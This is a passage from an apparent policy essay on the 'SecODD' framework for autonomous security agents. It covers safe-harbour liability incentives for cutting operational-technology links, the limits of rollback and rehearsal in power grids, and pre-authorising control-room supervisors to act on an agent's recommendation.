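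Checklists are defensible because the realistic alternative is often worse. Many operators probably rely on a vendor's default settings, which nobody in the company has discussed. Some conditions also test performance more than paperwork, such as whether an analyst can stop the agent at 3 a.m., but only if the drills are unannounced.

A safe harbour would also shift losses onto customers, unevenly. Liability law may make operators too slow to disable an account and too quick to cut the OT link. Protection from other people's claims would barely speed up disabling accounts, because a wrongful lockout mainly damages the operator's own business.

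A safe harbour could do harm by encouraging the operator to cut the OT link too readily. In the earlier example, a wrongful cut cost $20 million, of which the operator paid $5 million, and cutting without asking was worthwhile for the operator only above 91% confidence. Suppose a safe harbour reduces the operator's share to $1 million. With the same $0.4 million cost of delay and a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes, that threshold drops to about 67%. At 80% confidence, the operator expects to lose $0.20 million by cutting the link at once and $0.36 million by asking first, so it cuts. The expected loss to all parties is $4 million if it cuts at once and $1.12 million if it asks first.

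Legislators could avoid this by limiting the safe harbour to office systems, or by protecting operators from fines while leaving injured customers free to claim. They could also require operators to show that they can pay. *SecODD* proposes "financial responsibility" for its highest tier, but doesn't specify how much. Insurance that covers mistakes as well as attacks would probably correct the delay over accounts better than a safe harbour, since it would pay for the operator's own losses.

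### When rollback fails in OT

All these schemes rely heavily on the ability to reverse mistakes, which is least reliable in operational technology. Reconnecting a cable takes seconds, but the equipment on either side may not return to its previous state. Controllers may have lost their data, and operators may already have changed settings by hand. At the electricity company, software that shut down when it lost access to its licence server might need a manual restart.

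*SecODD* measures recovery from the start of the rollback to the return of a safe state, which leaves out the time before anyone realises that a rollback is needed. If the control room takes 40 minutes to connect its failed screens with the agent's action and then restores the link in two, the recorded recovery time is two minutes, although customers would have been without power for much longer.

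Rehearsal is difficult for the same reason. An office team can practise isolating a laptop every week, but a utility can't disconnect a live control room just to see whether it comes back. It can use a simulator or wait for planned maintenance, but neither reproduces a storm with trees falling on lines. The framework suspends authority after a failed rehearsal, which doesn't help much if the rehearsals are too easy to expose problems.

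For actions that staff can't reliably undo, *SecODD* requires a documented lowest-risk fallback instead of a rollback. That suits equipment with a known safe state, such as a train that can stop or a reactor that can shut down. Electricity grids have no single equivalent, because cutting power is itself harmful. Protective relays on a grid act alone only after engineers have studied each disconnection, and a utility would need similar studies before it let an agent cut the OT link.

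Until then, the utility could authorise the control room's shift supervisor in advance to cut the link when the agent recommends it, without telephoning anyone. The approval would list the signs that justify a cut. During planned maintenance, the supervisor's team would practise running the grid with the link down.
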